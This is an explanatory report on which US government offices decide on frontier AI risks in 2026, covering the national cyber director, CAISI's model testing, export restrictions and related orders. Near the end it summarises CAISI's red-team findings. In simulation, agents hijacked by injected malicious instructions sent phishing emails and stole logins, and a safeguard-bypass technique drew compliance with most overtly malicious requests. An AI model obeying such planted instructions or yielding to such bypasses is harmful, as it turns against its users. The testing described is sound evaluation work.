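# Who in the US government decides on frontier AI risks: cyber directors, commerce officials and security agencies

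## Which decisions about frontier AI does the US executive branch take, and who takes part?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and no federal agency licenses models before they go on sale. As of October 2026, Congress had passed no law that broadly regulates AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Officials who want to influence a frontier model therefore rely on older statutes on exports, procurement and cybersecurity, on presidential orders, and on voluntary agreements with companies. About a dozen offices take part, and which of them matter depends on the decision.

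Much of their work starts from a pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model before its release. Testers give the model tasks they can score, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a program, and record how far it gets. They also test its safeguards, meaning the training, filters and access rules intended to keep it from giving dangerous help. The two results can differ, since a model able to explain how to make a toxic compound may still refuse to do so, or may refuse only when asked bluntly.

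A chemistry test from October 2026 covers both AI models' capabilities and their safeguards. Scale AI, a company that builds such tests, wrote it with CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test has 600 questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes, and Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models. By Scale's figures, the models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model about 67%. Scale also found that models that flagged a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases.

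### Why hacking ability drew in security officials

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos to approved organisations only, and OpenAI put similar limits on its GPT-5.5-Cyber. Both companies presented their models as unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. R&D World (2026) collected early results from Project Glasswing, the restricted programme around Mythos. Mozilla used the model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high-severity or critical. Across roughly 50 partners, Mythos flagged more than 10,000 serious "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. These counts appear to come from Anthropic and its partners rather than independent testers.

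A hospital or power company with early access to a model that finds unpatched flaws can repair its systems, but an attacker with the same model can break in before the repair is made. When to release a model and who gets it first therefore became security questions. They fell to two agencies that already dealt with network defence, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects classified networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks. A law-firm analysis on Mondaq describes months of reported argument inside the administration between officials who feared faster cyberattacks and others who feared regulation. According to the analysis, Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber reshaped the administration's approach.

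The outcome was Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (the June order), published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order includes a category called "covered frontier model", for which models qualify through their cyber capabilities alone. A model that excelled at chemistry or biology but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it.

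### Five kinds of decision

This section divides officials' decisions into five kinds, because an office with strong influence over one kind often has none over another.

The executive branch usually starts by measuring a model's capabilities. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to Commerce Department figures in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In July, NIST announced a separate platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The June order provides for a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the NSA director determines which models are covered. A score has consequences only where a law, an order or an agreement attaches them.

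Advising the developer is separate from testing the model, though the same people may do both. An official who has seen the results can urge a company to repair a safeguard, delay release, or give banks and utilities access before the public, but the company can refuse. Under the June order, developers may give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners (organisations that receive a restricted model ahead of general release) get it, and officials and developers may choose those partners together. It is uncertain how free developers are to decline in practice. The legal analysis on Mondaq predicted that participation would be close to compulsory because staying out could damage a company's reputation, but it was written before the testing framework existed. Outsiders cannot easily check that prediction against the framework. *White House finalizes voluntary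 AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but withheld the document, the metrics and the starting date. The White House had still not released the text in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

Officials can also phrase advice as a command. In October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, told companies that late notification of incidents would "not be tolerated". The task force held its first official meeting that same week. The White House said participants did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

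Valid restrictions on access or exports are legally binding. In June 2026 the government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the administration as "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and contrasts this with the voluntary approach of the June order. The two approaches can legally coexist. The order includes a disclaimer that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, but another clause preserves any authority departments already have by law. The disclaimer would therefore protect a company from a new licensing scheme under that section, but not from existing export-control powers.

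The executive branch also decides which AI companies the government buys from. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. The dispute was about how the military could use the model and had little to do with test scores. Tom's Hardware reports that a federal judge later called the move "Orwellian" and that two lawsuits were still open in May. Trump then made supplier behaviour a general criterion. His national security memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

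Finally, the president sets policy across agencies through orders and memoranda that White House staff prepare. These establish who leads, who joins the meetings and what the common deadline is. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to fifteen officials, including the treasury secretary and the national cyber director. The secretary of commerce is not among them, although his department openly tests more unreleased models than any other.

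Several of these decisions can affect the same company at once. In May 2026, the Pentagon was phasing out Anthropic's products while the Commerce Department was announcing a renegotiated testing agreement with the company.

### White House offices and departments

The offices in the table below fall into two groups. The first group belongs to the Executive Office of the President, or the White House in the broad sense. The heads of these offices advise the president, convene the departments and negotiate the wording of policy, but they generally cannot order a company to do anything. For example, the national cyber director leads an office that Congress created in 2021 to coordinate cybersecurity policy, and has no power to keep a model off the market.

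Departments and their agencies hold powers that Congress has delegated to them by statute. For example, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the commerce secretary to require a licence for certain exports, and a company that ships without one risks fines or prosecution. Each power has limits. CISA, for example, can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies but not to AI developers. A president can tell a secretary how to use a statutory power and dismiss one who refuses, but cannot create a new power by signing an order.

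The wording of the June order partly follows this division. Under the order, the secretaries of the treasury, war and homeland security "shall" build the testing framework "in consultation with" White House officials and Commerce. Those consulted take part but have no veto. Commerce has no lead role here, although it has statutory powers of its own.

The coordinating offices' formal powers look weak, but in practice an aide who speaks for the president can settle a matter that formally belongs to a secretary. The Super Intelligence Force reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Trump's announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Lines of authority can also change without any published document. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that two former officials, speaking anonymously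 to the Associated Press, said the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. The table shows the formal arrangements.

"Pentagon" here means the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. CAISI became CAISSI in autumn 2026, around the time Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* dates that order to 29 September.

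| Office | Legal basis | Decisions it takes part in |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), White House | National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 | Policy across agencies; a consulting role in measurement under the June order |
| National Security Council, White House | National Security Act of 1947 | Policy across agencies |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy, White House | National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act of 1976 | Policy across agencies; the president's science assistant, usually also its director, has a consulting role in measurement |
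| NIST, Commerce | Founding act of 1901; National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Measuring |
| CAISI, within NIST | No statute of its own | Measuring; advising developers |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Restricting exports and access |
| NSA, within the Pentagon | Presidential memorandum of 1952; National Security Agency Act of 1959 | Measuring hacking ability; designating covered frontier models |
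| CISA, Homeland Security | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018 | Joint design of the testing framework; advice on early access |
| Treasury | Founding act of 1789; its model-testing role comes from the June order | Joint design of the testing framework; leads a clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Energy | Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977 | Measuring nuclear risks; advising industry on security under NSPM-11 |
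| Pentagon | National Security Act of 1947; Title 10 of the US Code | Buying; joint design of the testing framework through the NSA |
| Director of national intelligence | Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 | Policy across agencies, as chair of the Super Intelligence Force; advising industry on security under NSPM-11 |

The National Security Council row leaves out much routine coordination. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), for example, a member of the council's staff chairs the committee that oversees the defence of national security systems, whose members include the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The last row reflects a recent change. The director of national intelligence heads the intelligence agencies and is the president's principal intelligence adviser, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains.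 That post carries no authority over commercial software, so Jay Clayton has a part in AI policy mainly because Trump gave him the task force. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also sit on it, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

The bodies in this table that test AI are separate from those that can compel companies, even within the Commerce Department. BIS has the most direct power to tell a company who may not receive its technology. CAISI has a long record of testing but the weakest legal basis of the bodies listed. By May 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills drafted to give it a permanent one.

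### History: the arrangement from 2023 to 2025

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, to require developers to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Commerce founded the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, the same year. In 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 made the institute the companies' main contact for voluntary testing. It assigned classified testing of cyber risk to the NSA and of nuclear and radiological risk to the Energy Department.

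Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. BIS had proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but never finished it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and spoke against regulation "under the guise of national security", though Tom's Hardware judges that its core work stayed largely the same. In July 2025 the AI Action Plan, the administration's policy programme, gave CAISI the lead in evaluations related to national security. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) notes that the October 2024 memorandum stayed in force for more than sixteen months after the order was revoked, until NSPM-11 replaced it. By then the June order had given the NSA director the decision on which models count as dangerously capable at hacking, and had given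 Commerce a consulting role.

### Timeline, March to December 2026

- March: The Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk.
- April: Anthropic releases Mythos to about 50 approved organisations.
- April: CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, loses the post after four days.
- May: Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let CAISI test their models before release.
- 2 June: Trump signs the June order, and Anthropic announces that it will widen access to Mythos to about 200 organisations.
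- 5 June: Trump signs NSPM-11, on AI in the military and intelligence agencies.
- June: The government bars foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the June restriction).
- 3 August: The White House declares the testing framework final without publishing it.
- August: Members of Congress begin asking why CAISI has stopped publishing its safety reports, according to the Associated Press story in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.
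- 29 September: Trump and six companies sign the Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI controls, and he issues an executive order on "super intelligence" the same day, as Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported.
- 4 October: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, with Clayton at its head.
- 15 October: The task force adopts its charter, which starts a 120-day clock.
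- 6 November: Trump names Stephen Miller to replace Susie Wiles as White House chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump installs Stephen Miller as White House chief of staff* (2026).
- 8 November: The Associated Press publishes the anonymous account of CAISI officials reporting to a White House office.
- 2 December: ONCD, the NSA and CISA state jointly that recent AI discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.
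- 3 December: Task force members meet the Accord's signatories, who agree to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

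## What can the national cyber director do?

Sean Cairncross was national cyber director from August 2025 to November 2026. According to the Wall Street Journal, he helped lead the White House response to Claude Mythos and put the June order into practice. The law establishing his post gave him no authority over AI companies and no power to command federal agencies. Most of his influence on frontier AI appears to have come from his access to the president and senior colleagues. According to several anonymous accounts, he lost that influence when a new chief of staff wanted someone else in the job.

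### Duties under the 2021 statute

Congress created the office in the annual defence law that took effect on 1 January 2021. The codified text is in govinfo's *National Cyber Director*. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and can dismiss the director without giving a reason, because the director serves "at the pleasure of the President".

The director is the president's "principal advisor" on cybersecurity policy and strategy. Congress listed the subjects of this advice, which include data protection, supply chains, international norms and "emerging technology that may enhance, augment, or degrade" the country's ability to resist intrusions and recover from them. That section of the law does not mention AI, but its description of emerging technology covers a model that finds software flaws, though not one that helps someone design a toxin. The president may also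 give the director other duties.

The director also coordinates how agencies carry out the National Cyber Strategy, the administration's general plan for defending networks and countering attackers. The director checks how well and how cheaply each agency does its part, and reports to the president and Congress every year. The director also recommends changes to agencies' staffing or spending, but the agency heads decide whether to make them.

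Budget review has the same limit. The director examines agencies' annual budget proposals and advises whether they fit the strategy. If the Energy Department proposed too little for protecting its networks, the director could object but not move any money. The objection carries more weight if the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget, agrees. At his June 2025 confirmation hearing, Cairncross told senators that the office had been "empowered to work with" OMB on aligning agencies' budgets with policy, according to MeriTalk's *ONCD Nominee Pledges to Prioritize Interagency, Public-Private Partnerships*.

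The director's authority is strongest in preparing for major cyberattacks. The office leads the drafting of plans that set out each agency's role, makes sure that agencies rehearse them, and submits operational priorities to the president for approval. During an attack, the director is responsible for "ensuring" that the response follows the plans and that agencies consult the companies affected. But the director cannot force an agency to comply, as DeBacker (2021) pointed out in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, a legal analysis for the website Lawfare.

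### Limits on the director's powers

For these duties, Congress gave the director mostly the powers needed to run an office. The director can hire staff and consultants, sign contracts, and borrow employees from other agencies for up to three years if those agencies agree. A seemingly broader power lets the director issue "such rules and regulations as may be necessary" to carry out the job. But because the job consists of advising and coordinating, DeBacker concludes that these rules cannot create authority Congress did not grant. For example, the director could not use them to make OpenAI submit a model for testing.

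The table applies the statute to actions that could matter for frontier AI.

| Action | Can the director take it under the statute? | Relevant provision |
|---|---|---|
| Advise the president on models that can hack | Yes | Subsection (c)(1)(A) |
| Discuss a model's cyber risks with its developer | Yes, in support of CISA, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads | Subsection (c)(1)(F) |
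| Require a developer to test, delay or restrict a model | No | No provision grants this power |
| Change an agency's cyber budget | No, only advise on it | Subsection (c)(1)(C) |
| Order an agency to repair its systems | No | Subsection (f)(1) leaves agency heads' authority unchanged |
| Direct a military or intelligence operation | No | Subsections (f)(4) and (f)(6) |
| Declassify the results of a model test | No, if they are classified intelligence | Subsection (f)(7) |

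### Comparison with the National Security Council and CISA

Before 2021, the main cyber official in the White House was a coordinator on the National Security Council staff. Presidents could create or abolish that post at will, and the Senate had no vote on who held it. Congress made the office of the national cyber director permanent, but DeBacker argues that a president can still leave the director's post empty or take cybersecurity advice from someone else.

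The National Security Council's staff also kept much of the responsibility for cyber issues. They help the president coordinate military and intelligence operations, which the national cyber director is not allowed to direct. Under the statute, the director offers the council advice on cyber policy "for their consideration". In November 2026 Marco Rubio led the council's staff as national security adviser. He was also secretary of state, so he ran a department and sat in the cabinet.

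The director of CISA has a more operational job than the national cyber director. Both need Senate confirmation, but the director of CISA runs an agency that can issue binding directives. If an AI model found a serious flaw in software used across the government, the national cyber director could bring the agencies together and propose a deadline for repairs, and the director of CISA could order civilian agencies to meet it.

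Even a national cyber director who coordinates well depends on agencies like CISA having enough people to do the work, and the administration had weakened CISA by the time Cairncross left on 19 November. At a Senate hearing that day, Democratic Senator Elissa Slotkin asked Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee to lead CISA, about the agency's loss of 1,000 staff and $385 million from its budget. LoSapio, a former security chief at the software company Palantir, replied that he could not comment from outside the agency (Gooding, 2026, *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears*).

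### Cairncross and frontier AI

Before becoming national cyber director, Cairncross was chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee and led the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a government foreign aid agency. Both earlier directors had worked at the NSA, but Cairncross told senators, "I don't have a technical background in cyber." He argued that he had managed large organisations and dealt with foreign attacks on their systems, and that he would rely on specialists. The Senate confirmed him by 59 votes to 35 on 2 August 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Sean Cairncross?* (2026).

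The main account of Cairncross's part in AI policy is a Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. It describes him as one of the faces of the administration's AI strategy, who helped lead the response to Mythos in spring 2026 and worked closely with Rubio and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It does not identify any decision about Mythos that he made alone.

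According to the same article, Cairncross also implemented the June order, although the order gave his office only a consulting role. Both can be true, because an official without a vote can still call meetings, press departments to meet deadlines and settle disagreements over wording. These tasks resemble the coordination Congress had in mind in 2021. It is unclear how far the departments deferred to him.

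Cairncross described his aims on 29 September, the day Trump and six companies signed the Accord, in an interview recorded for a telecommunications conference. He said the administration wanted to avoid a "top-down regulatory regime" that would apply uniformly across industry and could slow innovation, MeriTalk reported. He traced the debate over AI regulation to what he called "the Mythos moment". In his view, capable models were mostly exposing security problems that organisations had neglected for decades, such as outdated systems and devices that manufacturers no longer support. He therefore wanted the operators of important systems to get the best technology quickly.

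Cairncross objected to uniform rules, but he could support voluntary testing of the kind in the June order and still disagree with others about how hard officials should press companies to take part. The Journal's article in Hindustan Times says he "clashed at times" with colleagues and technology executives over how to increase oversight of leading models without burdensome regulation. The article doesn't name his opponents, describe specific disputes, or say whether he wanted more oversight than they did or less. No other published account of the clashes has come to light, so they are weak evidence of what he wanted in private.

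### The outages of November 2026

Within about a week in mid-November, technical failures hit Microsoft's services, several banks, air traffic control and the NSA's internal network. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a nationwide ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off. According to a Congressional Research Service report cited by IBTimes UK, the incident affected 17 of the FAA's 22 air traffic control centres.

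Officials denied that there had been an attack. Clayton told lawmakers on 18 November that the failures were separate, came from maintenance and technical changes, and were not state-sponsored, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump ousts cyber director after tech outages spark criticism*. MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* reported that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy later told senators a misconfigured router had caused the ground stop. He put much of the blame on L3Harris, the contractor responsible for replacing the router, and said the company had not handed over its logs, according to FedScoop's *Duffy teases changes to tech leadership at Transportation Department*. Duffy had a reason to blame the contractor, since senators were also criticising his department's oversight of it. The department has asked its inspector general to examine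 both the contractor and the department's oversight.

AI may have contributed to the outages indirectly. The Journal's article in Hindustan Times attributes them to software patches for flaws that AI had identified, but gives no source. This could be consistent with Clayton's explanation, because many organisations rushing to patch their own systems could suffer unconnected failures. It fits less well with Duffy's account of the ground stop, which concerns a router and its configuration. Clayton declined to answer reporters' questions about alleged cyberattacks on the FBI and the Department of Agriculture.

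Cairncross's office ran none of the systems that failed, and IBTimes UK notes that there is no verified evidence that his decisions caused the outages. It is also unclear whether the office's incident response duties applied. Under the statute, an incident can count as a major cyberattack because of its effect, even if nobody intended harm. But the general federal definition of an "incident" mainly covers harm done to systems without lawful authority and breaches of security rules, so it may not include a mistake by an authorised contractor. Critics could more reasonably fault the White House's communication, and Democrats did say that the administration had been slow to explain the failures.

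### Conflicting accounts of Cairncross's removal

On 19 November a White House official told CBS News that Cairncross would leave. The administration has not publicly confirmed the reason, and anonymous officials gave reporters conflicting accounts.

Many of those who explained Cairncross's removal as national cyber director cited his qualifications. Two White House officials told Axios that Stephen Miller, the new chief of staff, had pushed him out, and one said Cairncross "lacked the strong cyber credentials to perform the job" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kirsten Davies replaces Cairncross as US national cyber director*). A source close to the White House told Reuters that Cairncross was "fired" with the president's full support. Someone familiar with the change gave the Wall Street Journal the same explanation, and CBS News reported that Miller had wanted him gone for some time.

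Other sources said that Cairncross had chosen to leave. Two of them told Axios that his departure was amicable, and two people, including a senior White House official, told the news site Semafor that he had resigned voluntarily. He did not want to serve another two years, according to one account, or wanted to leave before a Democratic majority in the Senate made it harder to confirm a successor, according to another.

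The outages also came up. A person familiar with the situation told Semafor reporter Shelby Talcott that "this past week exposed that" Miller was right about needing someone new. Her posts appear in *Resigned or Fired?* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. Cairncross declined to comment to Reuters on why he left. In a statement that Axios quoted, he called serving Trump "the honor of a lifetime".

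The timing suggests that Miller's arrival was the main cause. Trump named Miller on 6 November, a week before the ground stop, and a White House official told Semafor that replacing Cairncross was one of Miller's first tasks. The search for a successor may have begun before most of the outages, which perhaps only sped up the change. Cairncross's lack of technical experience was already known, as senators had discussed it 17 months earlier. He may also have resigned because he knew he was about to be dismissed, in which case both groups of sources could be describing the same events. Counting the sources on each side would not settle the matter, because the same officials may have spoken to several newsrooms.

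### Davies's nomination and Clayton's temporary role

Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed him as national cyber director. The White House announced the choice on 20 November in *President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director* (2026). Davies had led cybersecurity at Unilever and Estée Lauder and held security posts at Barclays Africa, Hewlett Packard and Siemens. The Senate had confirmed her for the Pentagon job by 53 votes to 43 in December 2025, according to Outlook India's *America's Cyber Defences Get A New Boss*.

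At the Pentagon, she suspended a requirement that outside assessors check defence contractors' cybersecurity and began a review of the programme, MeriTalk reported. That decision concerned contractors' own networks, so it is limited evidence of how she would treat AI developers. In the passages MeriTalk quoted from her post accepting the new job, she wrote about modernising systems and training cyber specialists. Her views on testing or restricting frontier models remain unclear.

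Davies was at first going to serve as acting director, without a Senate vote. Within days, Trump decided to nominate her for the permanent post after "overwhelming" support from industry and government, a White House official said (Matishak, 2026, *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar*). The published evidence for that support is thinner, since the statements of praise in the White House release, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *National Cyber Director Selected* (2026), all come from people in government.

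Once nominated, Davies could not serve as acting director, because the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 bars most nominees from temporarily holding the post they are nominated for. A White House official told MeriTalk that she would be a senior adviser in the office until the Senate voted. Clayton became acting director instead, while remaining director of national intelligence and chair of the Super Intelligence Force (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*).

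The dispute over Cairncross's exit could matter legally under the same act. The act lets a president choose a temporary replacement when an officer "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job, but lawyers disagree over whether this includes officers the president has fired. Clayton's appointment is easier to defend legally if Cairncross resigned.

Trump formally nominated Davies on 30 November. Asianet Newsable's *President Trump Sends 10 New Nominations to Senate Amid Cyber Shakeup* reports that she was among the ten people named in that day's White House notice, *Nominations Sent to the Senate* (2026). By early December there were no reports of a hearing or a vote.

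Davies has little time to be confirmed before the Senate changes hands in January 2027. Republicans were trying to confirm as many of Trump's nominees as possible before then, including a package of 103 (Neenan, 2026, *Thuman Excluded from Senate Republicans' Package of Trump Nominees*). It is unclear whether the package includes Davies, whose nomination reached the Senate only two days before that report. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends, her nomination will lapse and Trump will have to resubmit it to a Senate that Democrats control.

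### Influence from law and from access to the president

A president can give the national cyber director much more legal power than the 2021 statute does. Under a separate law, presidents may delegate many of their powers to Senate-confirmed officials, who include the director but not most White House aides. DeBacker suggests several powers that would suit the office. With delegated authority under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the director could require companies to report foreign cyberattacks. The director could also be given power under the Defense Production Act, which Biden used in 2023 to require reports from AI developers, to compel companies to supply information needed for national defence.

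With such a delegation, the director could demand certain information from AI companies without new legislation. There is no public sign that Trump gave Cairncross this power. His known work on AI consisted of coordinating officials, negotiating and speaking for the administration. The statute allowed him to do all of this, but it did not require Trump to listen to him or departments to accept his proposals.

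The coordinating work seems to have depended little on the statute, since the president could assign much the same work to an official outside ONCD. Before Clayton became acting director, he had already worked on cybersecurity with ONCD, the National Security Council, the NSA and the Treasury, a White House official told MeriTalk. He did so as chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a position Trump had created by announcement.

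Still, the law gave Cairncross some advantages that personal access alone would not have. He had a permanent staff, a recognised reason to attend meetings on AI and hacking, and a right to comment on agencies' budgets. The office also continued after he left, and on 2 December, under an acting director, it joined the NSA and CISA in a public statement on AI and cryptography. There are no public examples of agencies changing a decision about a model because the director had used one of these statutory rights, which would make a stronger case for the law's importance.

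Such examples would be hard for outsiders to find. DeBacker argues that the office is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records, because it only advises and assists the president. He also expected the executive branch to make Congress seek information from other agencies before asking the office. Democrats could face that obstacle in 2027 if they request the office's records on Mythos or the June order.

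## How does the Commerce Department test AI models?

The national cyber director advises and coordinates, while CAISI, the Commerce Department's small testing centre, does most of the model testing that the government discusses openly. CAISI works under voluntary agreements with companies and cannot stop a company from releasing a model. It also has little protection from the rest of the administration. In 2026, according to anonymous accounts, White House officials pushed out its director and had the centre pause its public reports.

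### The agreement and the model

CAISI cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover joint research and testing before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put fast innovation ahead of guardrails.

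The texts of the agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot check how early a company must deliver a model, how long CAISI may keep it, or who may see the results. The announcement was also hard to find for a time. On 11 May, Reuters reporter Courtney Rozen found that the link to it led to an error page and later to CAISI's home page. Commerce gave no explanation, according to Transformer's July 2026 analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The removal doesn't show that the agreements had lapsed, and the announcement remained available in a NIST email bulletin.

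Once a company has signed an agreement, it gives CAISI access to its model, often in a version with reduced safeguards or none. With full safeguards, the model's refusals could hide a skill that an attacker might later find a way to use. NIST says only that developers "frequently" provide such versions, so some tests may have used models with their safeguards on, and those tests could understate what the models can do.

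CAISI doesn't need an agreement to test open-weight models, because their developers publish the files needed to run them. It can therefore test Chinese models whose developers have made no commitments to the US government. For example, CAISI itself ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud hardware.

### Tests, outside experts and feedback

CAISI's tests focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI also checks foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour and signs of foreign influence on their answers.

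CAISI has published more on hacking than on any other risk. Some of its tests are puzzles in which a model must find and exploit a flaw in a program. Others use a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. The model starts with access to one part of the network and must complete a chain of steps to reach its target.

CAISI has published far less on biological and chemical risks. The chemistry benchmark it wrote with Scale AI is the main public example. CAISI may be holding back other results because they would show attackers which model is most useful to them, but it has not confirmed this.

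Agents, AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, are harder to score. For example, testers who check only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way, Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). According to the same article, there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

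Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests, and they regularly comment on the tests through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a task force that CAISI convenes. For example, CAISI's programmers can see that a model has answered a question about a pathogen, but they may need a weapons specialist to judge whether the answer would help an attacker. NIST lists the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies as CAISI's partners, but does not say which belong to TRAINS.

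The agreements also support testing in classified environments, although CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. The June order assigned the classified benchmark of hacking ability to other agencies, including the NSA.

Finally, CAISI shares its findings with the developer. NIST says that the agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements".

There is little public evidence of how often this feedback changes a product. Transformer checked the safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable. Both companies' documents list several vulnerabilities that Britain's AI Security Institute found, but none from CAISI. The companies may have fixed flaws that CAISI reported privately and left them out of the documents. NIST counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but did not say how many led to a change or how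 many took place before release.

### What CAISI cannot require

CAISI cannot block a release. No law gives it authority over developers, so it cannot make a company sign an agreement, hand over a model, fix a flaw or wait for test results. A company could promise in its agreement to delay a release until CAISI finishes testing, but NIST's announcement mentions no such promise.

According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. In June 2026, CAISI seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the Commerce Department restricted access to it. Transformer's analysis says the test had little influence on the decision, even though CAISI is part of the department.

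CAISI's results can still matter when others choose to use them. An official who wants to restrict a model needs some account of what it can do, and a company may want to fix a flaw before customers find it. In June, OpenAI called for CAISI to be strengthened, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. This suggests OpenAI saw some benefit in federal testing, though a company may also prefer a voluntary tester to a regulator.

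### Published evaluations of DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI does not appear to have published a separate report on any US model in 2025 or 2026, though its reports on Chinese models include American models for comparison. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 partly explains this imbalance, since it directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models.

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It tested them on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best US model did better than the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the US model solved over 20% more tasks.

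The gap in security was wider. CAISI gave AI agents malicious instructions meant to divert them from their users' tasks. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents based on the US frontier models. In the simulation, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or stole login details. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the US models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did.

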